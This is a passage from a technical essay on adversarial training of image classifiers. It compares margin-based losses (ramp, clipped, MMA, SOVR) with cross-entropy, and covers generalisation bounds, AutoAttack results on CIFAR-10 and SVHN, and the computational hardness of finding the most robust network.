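| Average margin loss | $x-1$ | 60% | $-1$ | 62.5% |
| Largest margin loss | $x-0.5$ | 100% | $0$ | 0% |
| Clipped, $\kappa=0.2$ | $x-0.5$ | 100% | $-0.2$ | 62.5% |
| Ramp, $\rho=0.2$ | $x-0.5$ | 100% | $x-0.5$ | 75% |

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues that no continuous function of the margin is consistent over linear models. They fix the loss and then find a distribution on which it fails, whereas here $\rho$ depends on the data.

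### Margins that take only two values

In one special case the plain average needs no repair. Suppose that the worst-case margin loss is always $-a$ on an example the network gets right and $c$ on one it gets wrong, with $a>0$ and $c\ge0$. The average is then

$$
-a\,\mathrm{AA}+c\,(1-\mathrm{AA}) = c-(a+c)\,\mathrm{AA},
$$

which falls as adversarial accuracy rises. The two measures rank all networks identically. This is the form that the theorem of Le and colleagues requires, a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant.

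A whole fixed-structure class can't usefully satisfy this condition. When all parameters are zero, all logits are equal, so every $M_i$ is 0. $M_i$ changes continuously as the parameters move through the box, so it can't go from 0 to another value without taking every value in between. If it can take only two values, it must be 0 for every network, and then no network gets any sample right.

The condition can hold for networks with hard outputs, which are 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. Apart from ties, the average worst-case margin loss of these networks is $1-2\,\mathrm{AA}$. But hard outputs, like the 0-1 loss, have no useful slope for gradient descent.

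### Choosing the width of the ramp

The ramp guarantee is the most general of the four, but it depends on the margins of a network that nobody has found yet, so a trainer can't know a suitable $\rho$ in advance. A suitable $\rho$ may also be very small. In the experiment of Awasthi and colleagues with a margin of 0.109 and an attack radius of 0.1, the worst-case margin is only 0.009, so the guarantee covers a worst-case ramp only up to a width of 0.009.

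Widening the ramp slightly can lead to a worse network. On the eight examples, minimizing the average ramp loss with $\rho=0.2$ selects the network with the largest adversarial accuracy. With $\rho=0.25$, the average loss is 0.40 for $x-0.5$ and 0.375 for the constant score −0.25, so minimizing it selects the constant score, and adversarial accuracy drops to 62.5%.

The solution does not show that $\rho$ was too large. On the five examples with $\rho=1$, the minimiser's average ramp loss equals its error rate, as it would with a suitable $\rho$.

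Any smaller positive $\rho$ is also suitable, so a tiny value is the safest choice in theory. In practice, a smaller $\rho$ narrows the ramp, so fewer examples lie on its slope, and the loss has zero gradient on the rest. Even for a suitable $\rho$, an exact minimiser would be hard to compute, because it would also minimise the adversarial 0-1 loss, a problem that Awasthi and colleagues describe as NP-hard for most classes of functions.

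Enlarging the box has the same effect as narrowing the ramp. In an ordinary layered network, the rescaling used earlier to shrink the parameters can also enlarge them, which multiplies all margins by the same factor. For any fixed $\rho$ or $\kappa$, a large enough box therefore contains a rescaled copy of a most robust network, with wide enough margins, but no box is large enough for the unclipped margin loss. On the five examples, $\rho=1$ meets the condition once $w$ and $b$ may range from −5 to 5, because $5x-2.5$ has a margin of 1 on every example.

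### From the training set to new data

All four guarantees concern the training examples. A network with the largest adversarial accuracy on them may do worse than another network on new data, and adversarial accuracy can be much lower on new data than on the training examples. Yin and colleagues cite an image network that was trained on CIFAR-10 by the method of Mądry and colleagues and had an adversarial accuracy of about 96% on the training images and 47% on the test images.

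Published bounds on this gap lead to a guarantee for the ramp loss. Suppose that, for every network in the class, the average worst-case ramp loss on new data exceeds its training value by at most $\Delta$. If $\rho$ is suitable for the training set, then

$$
\text{adversarial error of }\hat\theta\text{ on new data}\ \le\ \text{lowest adversarial error on the training set}+\Delta .
$$

The left side is at most the ramp loss on new data, which is at most $R_\rho(\hat\theta)+\Delta$. The finite-data guarantee gives the value of $R_\rho(\hat\theta)$.

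Yin and colleagues bound $\Delta$ with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the losses of some network in the class can follow random signs attached to the training examples. With $n$ independent training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
\Delta \le 2\,\mathfrak R + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},
$$

where $\mathfrak R$ is the complexity of the worst-case ramp losses. For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is only 0.018, so almost everything depends on $\mathfrak R$. The bound assumes a $\rho$ fixed before anyone sees the data. A trainer who tries $k$ values can replace $\delta$ with $\delta/k$, which costs little.

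The attack itself can make $\mathfrak R$ large. For linear classifiers with two classes, $d$ inputs and a weight vector of Euclidean length at most $W$, their result implies that an attacker limited in the maximum norm adds up to

$$
\frac{2\varepsilon W}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac dn}
$$

to the bound on $\Delta$. With 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $W=1$, this is about $0.016/\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$ it allows a gap of 16 percentage points, and at $\rho=0.01$ it exceeds 100 points and says nothing. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length removes the factor $\sqrt d$. Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the complexity of networks with limited weight matrices, and it contains $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ too.

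Deep networks took longer. Earlier bounds covered only linear or two-layer models, applied to a substitute for the worst-case loss, or grew much faster with the network's width or the number of inputs than bounds without an attacker. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, removed these extra factors. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the small term for $\delta$, their margin bound is

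$$
\Delta \lesssim \frac{\tilde B}{\rho\sqrt n}\ \prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\ \Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}.
$$

Here $\tilde B$ is the largest Euclidean length of an altered input, $s_i$ limits how much layer $i$ can stretch a vector, and $a_i$ limits the sum of the absolute values of that layer's weights. Halving $\rho$ doubles the bound, and offsetting this takes four times as many examples. *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, uses a different type of bound, PAC-Bayes, in which $\rho$ and the number of examples trade off in the same proportion.

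A larger box gives no advantage here, because only the margin relative to how much the network can stretch its input matters. Doubling every weight in a network without biases multiplies both its margins and the product of the $s_i$ by $2^L$.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that generalisation has nearly the same complexity with and without an attacker. In their formula, the attacker changes only $\tilde B$, and only slightly. An image with every pixel value at 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 27.7, and an attack at radius 8/255 adds at most 1.74. Their conclusion is about upper bounds, and it is hard to reconcile with the drop from 96% to 47%. Part of the explanation may be that margins are smaller under attack, so a suitable $\rho$ is smaller too.

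### When the best network on the sample is the wrong choice

Without limits on weights and margins, more data may not close the gap at all. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and an attacker for which no training method that must return a member of the class can guarantee a low adversarial error, however many examples it uses, even though some member makes no errors at all. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The difficulty is that simple predictions can have complicated errors under attack. For any number $m$, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 whose adversarial 0-1 losses have VC dimension at least $m$. The theorem does not show that the networks of any particular architecture form such a class.

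Two papers from 2026 get around the problem by letting many members of the class vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws random samples from the training set, finds a classifier with the lowest adversarial error on each, and takes the majority prediction at every input. If some member of the class makes no errors under attack, the vote's adversarial error on new data is at most of order

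$$
\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},
$$

where $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, obtain the same rate by keeping each example with probability one half. They also cover the case where every member makes errors. The excess over the best member's error is then at most of order $\sqrt{(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. Up to constant factors, these are the best possible rates even without an attacker.

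A vote helps because its members can have different weak points. Suppose each of 100 classifiers errs at one point near an example, and all these points are different. An attacker can then fool any one of the classifiers on that example, but not the vote, because 99 of the 100 are right at each of the points. To fool the vote, the attacker needs a single point where at least half of the classifiers are wrong.

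Minimising the ramp loss can produce the networks that vote. With two classes and a small enough $\rho$, the minimiser on each sample has the lowest adversarial error on that sample, as both methods require, apart from the treatment of ties. The number of networks may be large, though. Montasser shows that some classes need $2^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1}-1$ of these minimisations, no matter how much data is available. The resulting vote usually lies outside the fixed-structure class, so it is not the single network of given structure that Gao and colleagues promised.

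## What happens when networks are trained on margin losses

The guarantees for clipped and ramp losses and the counterexample to Gao and colleagues' claim all concern the exact minimiser of a loss. Nobody knows how close gradient descent comes to that minimiser in a deep network. Few experiments isolate the effect of the loss, and the results so far are mixed. In the largest comparison on fixed architectures, networks trained with the best-known margin method were 5 to 11 percentage points less robust than those trained with cross-entropy. Training with a loss that enlarges the margins of difficult examples made networks 0.6 to 2.9 points more robust.

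### Why researchers rarely train on the plain margin loss

A direct test would be to train the same architecture once on the margin loss and once on cross-entropy, then attack both networks with AutoAttack. Few such comparisons exist. Gao and colleagues trained two small networks on the margin loss but none on cross-entropy. The closest larger studies use related losses because the researchers had reasons to avoid the plain margin loss.

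In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found that the margin loss has unstable gradients, because the gradient involves only the right class and the strongest wrong class. If the two highest wrong logits for a cat picture, dog and horse, are nearly equal, a tiny update can change which is higher, and the gradient switches abruptly from one class to the other. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) objected that the strongest wrong class may not be the one whose logit an attacker can raise fastest. They also wanted a loss that is consistent when there are more than two classes, which the margin loss is not.

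Ding and colleagues replaced the maximum over wrong classes with a smooth version,

$$
L_{\mathrm{slm}}(z,y) = \ln\sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k} - z_y ,
$$

which exceeds the margin loss by at most $\ln(m-1)$, or 2.2 with ten classes. Cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+e^{L_{\mathrm{slm}}})$, so the gradients of the two losses on any one example point in the same direction. Ding and colleagues therefore trained on cross-entropy after all. What makes theirs a margin method is the choice of points at which they compute it.

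### Distance to the decision boundary

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, enlarges the distance from each example to the nearest error. For an example $x$ with right class $y$, this boundary distance is

$$
d_\theta(x,y) = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad L_{\mathrm{cw}}\big(z_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\ge 0 .
$$

A network classifies an example correctly under attack exactly when the example's boundary distance is greater than the attack radius. The margin can't be compared with the radius in this way, because it is a difference of logits and depends on their scale. In the toy classifier with its threshold at 0.50, the input 0.20 has a margin of 0.60 and a boundary distance of 0.30. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the margin to 6 and leaves the distance at 0.30. Relating the margin to the distance requires knowing how fast the logits change. If the difference between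 the right logit and any wrong one changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, the boundary distance is at least the margin divided by $S$. Here $S$ is 2 before the multiplication and 20 after it.

Ding and colleagues start from the objective

$$
\min_\theta\ \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\big) \;+\; \beta\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_{\mathrm{ce}}\big(z_\theta(x),y\big).
$$

Correctly classified examples count until their distance reaches the cap $d_{\max}$, and misclassified ones get ordinary cross-entropy with weight $\beta$. To increase a distance, the trainer finds the smallest change $\delta^*$ that causes an error and lowers the loss there. The point $x+\delta^*$ then becomes correctly classified, and the boundary moves further away. For smooth functions,

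$$
\nabla_\theta d_\theta = -\,\frac{\langle \nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|,\ \nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{cw}}\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta L_{\mathrm{cw}}\|^2}\ \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{cw}} .
$$

The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign, but the toy classifier shows that it is needed. Raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the margin loss at the old boundary by 0.02. Since the margin loss changes by 2 per unit of input, the distance grows by 0.01, so the loss and the distance change in opposite directions.

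In practice, the program runs a PGD attack on each correctly classified image, then searches along the line from the original image through the altered one for the point where the prediction changes. If that point is closer to the original than $d_{\max}$, the network trains on cross-entropy there. Ding and colleagues also added cross-entropy on unaltered images, with a weight of one third. Without this term, the loss around each image became so flat that the boundary was hard to find with the attack.

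The cap matters for the same reason as the floor in the clipped margin loss. On the five examples on a line, with $\beta=1$, a cap of 0.3 puts the threshold at 0.5, which is fully robust at radius 0.1. A cap of 0.55 puts the threshold at 0.75, where the three class 2 examples reach the cap but the two class 1 examples are only 0.05 from the boundary, so they fail under attack.

Ding and colleagues tested each of their CIFAR-10 networks with a combination of 320 PGD attacks, some made for that network and the rest for other networks. The table gives percentages, and all radii and caps are in units of 1/255.

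| Training method | Unaltered images | Attack radius 8 | Attack radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at radius 8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
| PGD at radius 16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| MMA with cap 12 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA with cap 20 | 86.56 | 46.89 | 16.55 |
| MMA with cap 32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

At radius 8, MMA did about as well as PGD training and clearly worse than TRADES, which was represented by a downloaded model. MMA's advantage was in covering several radii at once. With a cap of 32, it beat PGD at radius 8 on the stronger attack, without the large loss of ordinary accuracy seen with PGD at radius 16. Raising the cap did no harm at radius 8, so the fault in the five-example case did not appear here.

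### The same method under AutoAttack

These tests predate AutoAttack. Kanai and colleagues later trained networks of the same architectures with MMA and with cross-entropy, at radius 8/255 in the maximum norm, and attacked the networks with AutoAttack. They also tested their own loss, SOVR. Each entry in the table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then adversarial accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three training runs. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

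| Data and network | Cross-entropy | MMA | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 81.6 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 37.2 | 81.9 / 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.6 / 51.9 | 87.8 / 43.1 | 85.0 / 53.1 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 89.8 / 45.6 | 93.9 / 41.0 | 90.0 / 48.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.0 / 23.7 | 60.6 / 18.4 | 52.1 / 24.3 |

In every case, MMA was more accurate than cross-entropy on unaltered images but less robust under AutoAttack. On SVHN, a weaker attack, 100-step PGD, gave the opposite ranking for robustness, with MMA scoring 65.0% and cross-entropy 50.6%.

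Kanai and colleagues' comparison shows that a method designed to enlarge boundary distances need not enlarge the margins between logits. On the CIFAR-10 training images, under attack, the smaller MMA network had an average margin loss of +0.56, compared with −3.66 for the network trained on cross-entropy. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they kept MMA's original learning-rate schedule and attack settings. It also does not test the margin loss itself, since MMA computes cross-entropy at boundary points.

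SOVR applies a different loss to the examples with the highest margin losses in each batch, and cross-entropy to the rest. For the difficult examples it uses the one-vs-the-rest loss,

$$
L_{\mathrm{ovr}}(z,y) = -z_y + \sum_{k}\ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big),
$$

which pushes down every wrong logit separately. Kanai and colleagues proved that if gradient descent could move the logits freely, this loss would eventually produce margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87. Part of SOVR's lead in the table may come from tuning, because it has two extra settings, and they searched over both for the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

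Two further papers report gains from margin losses, but with less evidence. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that a margin-maximising version of cross-entropy significantly improved leading adversarial training methods. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) compared adversarially trained networks under attacks made for a separate cross-entropy network. The margin network remained more accurate at larger attack radii, although adversarial training narrowed the gap. Attacks made for another network are weaker than attacks on the network itself, so this result is only weak evidence about adversarial accuracy.

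### A lower average without more robustness

Kanai and colleagues also measured the average margin loss on attacked training images, which Gao and colleagues' game minimises. On SVHN, this loss was a poor predictor of adversarial accuracy.

| Training method on SVHN | Average margin loss, training images | Adversarial accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −7.55 | 45.6% |
| MART | −8.08 | 46.9% |
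| EWAT | −9.32 | 47.6% |
| SOVR | −7.59 | 48.5% |

EWAT, which gives more weight to examples with uncertain predictions, had by far the lowest average, but SOVR was more robust. SOVR and cross-entropy had almost the same average, but their accuracies differed by 2.9 points. These figures don't refute Theorem 4.4 on their own, because the averages come from the last training checkpoint and the accuracies from the best one, and a PGD attack only estimates the worst case.

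As the share of CIFAR-10 training examples that received the one-vs-the-rest loss rose from 0 to 100%, the average margin loss on the training images fell steadily. Adversarial accuracy on the test images peaked at a share of 40% and then declined, because the gap between training and test images kept widening.

None of these networks was close to a minimum in the theory's sense, either. Gao and colleagues restrict the parameters to a box, whereas these experiments used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without a box, scaling up the last layer's parameters would lower any negative average loss further. The experiments also used early stopping, which kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under a PGD attack rather than the lowest loss.

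### Minimum distance and average distance

If lowering the average margin loss is the wrong aim, an alternative is to enlarge the smallest margin. Wu and Yu (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that ordinary training already does this, but with a drawback. They use "margin" to mean an example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative if the example is misclassified.

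They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent then converges to the classifier with the largest minimum distance between the images and its boundary. This minimum rose throughout training, as the theorem predicts, but the average distance fell sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling. Moving the boundary away from the few nearest images brought it closer to most of the others. The same pattern appeared in six further models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from logistic regression to convolutional networks, though the distances for the nonlinear models are estimates.

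Wu and Yu conclude that the average distance is a better indicator of robustness than the minimum. Neither determines adversarial accuracy, which is the fraction of examples whose distance exceeds the attack radius. Suppose the radius is 0.10 and there are five examples. If all five are at distance 0.09, adversarial accuracy is 0%. If one is at 0.01 and four are at 0.30, the minimum is smaller, but the average is larger and accuracy is 80%. If two are at 1.00 and three are at 0.05, the average is larger still, at 0.43, but accuracy is only 40%.

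Wu and Yu tried to raise the average margin by adding a reward for large margins, measured in the network's last hidden layer and capped so that outliers would not dominate. They also limited how much each layer can stretch its input. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and a PGD attack of Euclidean length 0.2, the two changes together raised accuracy from 39.8% to 59.8%. The limit on stretching alone raised it to 58.7%. The reward made a larger difference at length 0.4, where accuracy was 38.7% with it and 32.5% with only the limit.

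Some of their MNIST figures suggest that the attack failed. An ordinary convolutional network kept 90.5% accuracy at length 1.0 and 87.5% at length 2.0, although doubling the length should reduce an undefended network's accuracy far more. All of these networks were trained without an attacker, so the results concern how ordinary training affects distances and don't cover adversarial training.

### Attacks that fall short and updates that cycle

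Adversarial training can fail to minimise the worst-case loss because the attack used in training finds a lower loss than the maximum, sometimes much lower. GAIRAT gives more weight to images on which PGD fools the network in few steps. In Kanai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 62.0% under PGD but 37.7% under AutoAttack. For such a network, the loss that training minimises is far below the true worst-case loss.

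The training schedule also affects the result. When Ding and colleagues trained a network with PGD at radius 24/255 from the start, it ended up with about 10% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, no better than guessing. When they raised the radius gradually to 24/255 over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% on unaltered images and 41.1% under attack at radius 8/255. Yet the two networks had almost the same adversarial accuracy at 24/255, the radius they were trained for, scoring 9.69% and 9.66%.

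Alternating updates can also cycle. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, studied linear classifiers with two classes. They call an input feature non-robust if its average value in each class is no further from zero than the attack radius, so an attacker can push the average to zero or past it. In their game, the attacker finds the worst shift for the current classifier, the classifier trains to completion on the shifted data, and these two steps repeat.

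A simple example shows the cycle with the margin loss. Suppose a feature averages 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, the radius is 0.10, and the feature's weight $w$ lies between −1 and 1.

1. Against $w=1$, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.05 and 0.05. The feature now points to the wrong class, and the average loss, $0.05w$, is lowest at $w=-1$.
2. Against $w=-1$, the attacker shifts the other way, to 0.15 and −0.15. The average loss is $-0.15w$, which is lowest at $w=1$, and the cycle starts again.

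The worst-case loss is $0.10|w|-0.05w$, and its minimum is at $w=0$, which neither step reaches. Balcan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a regularised hinge loss. If there are enough non-robust features, the classifier in alternating training keeps relying on them and never converges. Yet the game has an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the classifier is the same and gives those features zero weight. In a synthetic experiment, alternating training gave perfect accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. The researchers could compute the 0% exactly, because the distance from a point to a linear model's boundary has a formula.

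Practical training is less extreme because the network's weights change only slightly before the next attack. For a linear model with the hinge loss, the worst-case loss is convex in the weights, so training with step sizes that shrink slowly enough would reach the minimum, but this isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, look for cycles among the training examples. Networks train on small batches, and two examples in different batches can push the weights in opposite directions if the network represents them almost identically but their labels differ. Attacks make this more common because they move images towards other classes. In a one-parameter example, one batch has the loss $(w-1)^2$ and the other has $(w+1)^2$. With a step size of 0.25, alternating between the batches leaves $w$ switching between $-1/3$ and $1/3$ indefinitely, while training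 on both together settles at the best value, 0.

The paper presents such conflicts as a proof that training may not converge, but the proof relies on linear approximations over a single step. Shrinking the step size would also bring the alternating updates to 0. The proposed remedy pairs each attacked image with the most similar unaltered image and trains on both at once. Compared with the method it builds on, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.25% to 83.07% on unaltered images and from 48.33% to 48.58% under AutoAttack. These gains are small, so if cycling between batches is a serious obstacle, the remedy removes little of it.

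### The difficulty of finding the best network

Even with a perfect attacker, finding the most robust network would still be hard. A network robustly memorises a data set if it classifies every example correctly throughout the attack radius. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that robust memorisation is NP-hard for certain networks. A training method that always found the network with the largest adversarial accuracy, and could quickly count that network's errors, would solve this problem. For these networks, any loss whose minimiser is always the most robust network is therefore hard to minimise exactly, as the ramp loss is.

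Robust memorisation is computationally easier with larger networks. For $N$ examples with $n$ inputs each, Gao and colleagues can construct a robustly memorising network in polynomial time if it may have on the order of $Nn$ parameters, which is about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The hardness therefore comes from requiring a small fixed structure, as their claim about the margin loss does.

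*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorise robustly. The number depends on $r$, the ratio of the attack radius to the separation between differently labelled examples. If $r$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt n)$, about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is as many as memorising takes without an attacker. For CIFAR-10, that limit on $r$ is less than one ten-millionth. For moderate $r$, the paper's construction uses about $N n^{1/4} r^{1/2}$ parameters and still leaves some error, because a ReLU network's output cannot jump from one class to another. These counts matter for margin losses because minimising the largest loss is guaranteed to give the best network only if the class of networks contains one that is robust on every example.

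### Why records cannot identify the best network

In Bunzel's 2026 survey, a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse has the highest adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, at 75.28%. The average over the survey's 98 models is 53.44%. The models differ in architecture, training data and method, so their ranking does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Networks with the same architecture can differ widely in adversarial accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists two CIFAR-10 models with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture in fifth and forty-third place on RobustBench. Extra data can matter more than the loss. With cross-entropy, Kanai and colleagues reached 51.9% on a WideResNet-34-10, and 59.3% on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 with a million synthetic images and a different training recipe. Switching the smaller network to SOVR added only 1.6 points.

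A record isn't an upper bound on what its architecture can achieve, because another choice of parameters might do better. It isn't a strict lower bound either, because AutoAttack can miss errors. It is also measured on test images, while the claim of Gao and colleagues compares networks on the distribution or data set that the loss averages over.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out how much adversarial accuracy a loss gives up, one needs a class small enough to search completely. For linear classifiers with two classes, integer programming can do it. Write the labels as $y_i=\pm1$ and the score as $w\cdot x+b$. Under the maximum norm, the attacker's best shift lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The largest number of examples that any such classifier gets right under attack is then the solution of

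$$
\max_{w,b,s}\ \sum_i s_i \quad\text{such that}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 \ \ge\ \tau - M(1-s_i),\qquad s_i\in\{0,1\},
$$

with $w$ and $b$ in the box. Setting $s_i=1$ claims example $i$ as correct. The small number $\tau>0$ excludes ties, and $M$ is large enough to switch the condition off when $s_i=0$. Minimising the average margin loss or the clipped loss over the same class is a linear programme, and cross-entropy is a convex problem, so none of these comparisons depends on luck in training. The ramp loss needs integer variables of its own.

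A network with a hidden layer requires exhaustive search. With two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes, it has 12 parameters. If each can take five values, there are $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, possible networks. Verifying each one exactly takes little computation. The two lines where the hidden units switch on cut the attacker's square into at most four pieces, and the logits are linear on each piece, so the worst margin is at one of at most nine corners. Restricting the parameters to a grid is a fair test of Gao and colleagues' argument, because a finite set of networks always has a minimiser and the argument, if valid, would cover it.

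The five examples on a line show the procedure on a small scale. If $w$ and $b$ can each be any multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1, there are 441 networks, and 21 of them classify all five examples correctly under attack. The lowest average margin loss among these 21 is −0.22. Twenty other networks have a lower average, but each classifies only three examples correctly.

A full study would repeat this on many data sets, with different class proportions, parameter limits and attack radii, including some data sets on which no network is robust everywhere, since the losses differ most there. It would then train the same architecture by gradient descent from many starting points. The gap between the largest adversarial accuracy and the adversarial accuracy of a loss's exact minimiser is due to the loss. Any further difference between the exact minimiser and the trained networks is due to the training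 method. For somewhat larger networks, mixed-integer programming can still verify individual examples, but Wu and Yu note that it is NP-hard, so scaling up requires approximations.
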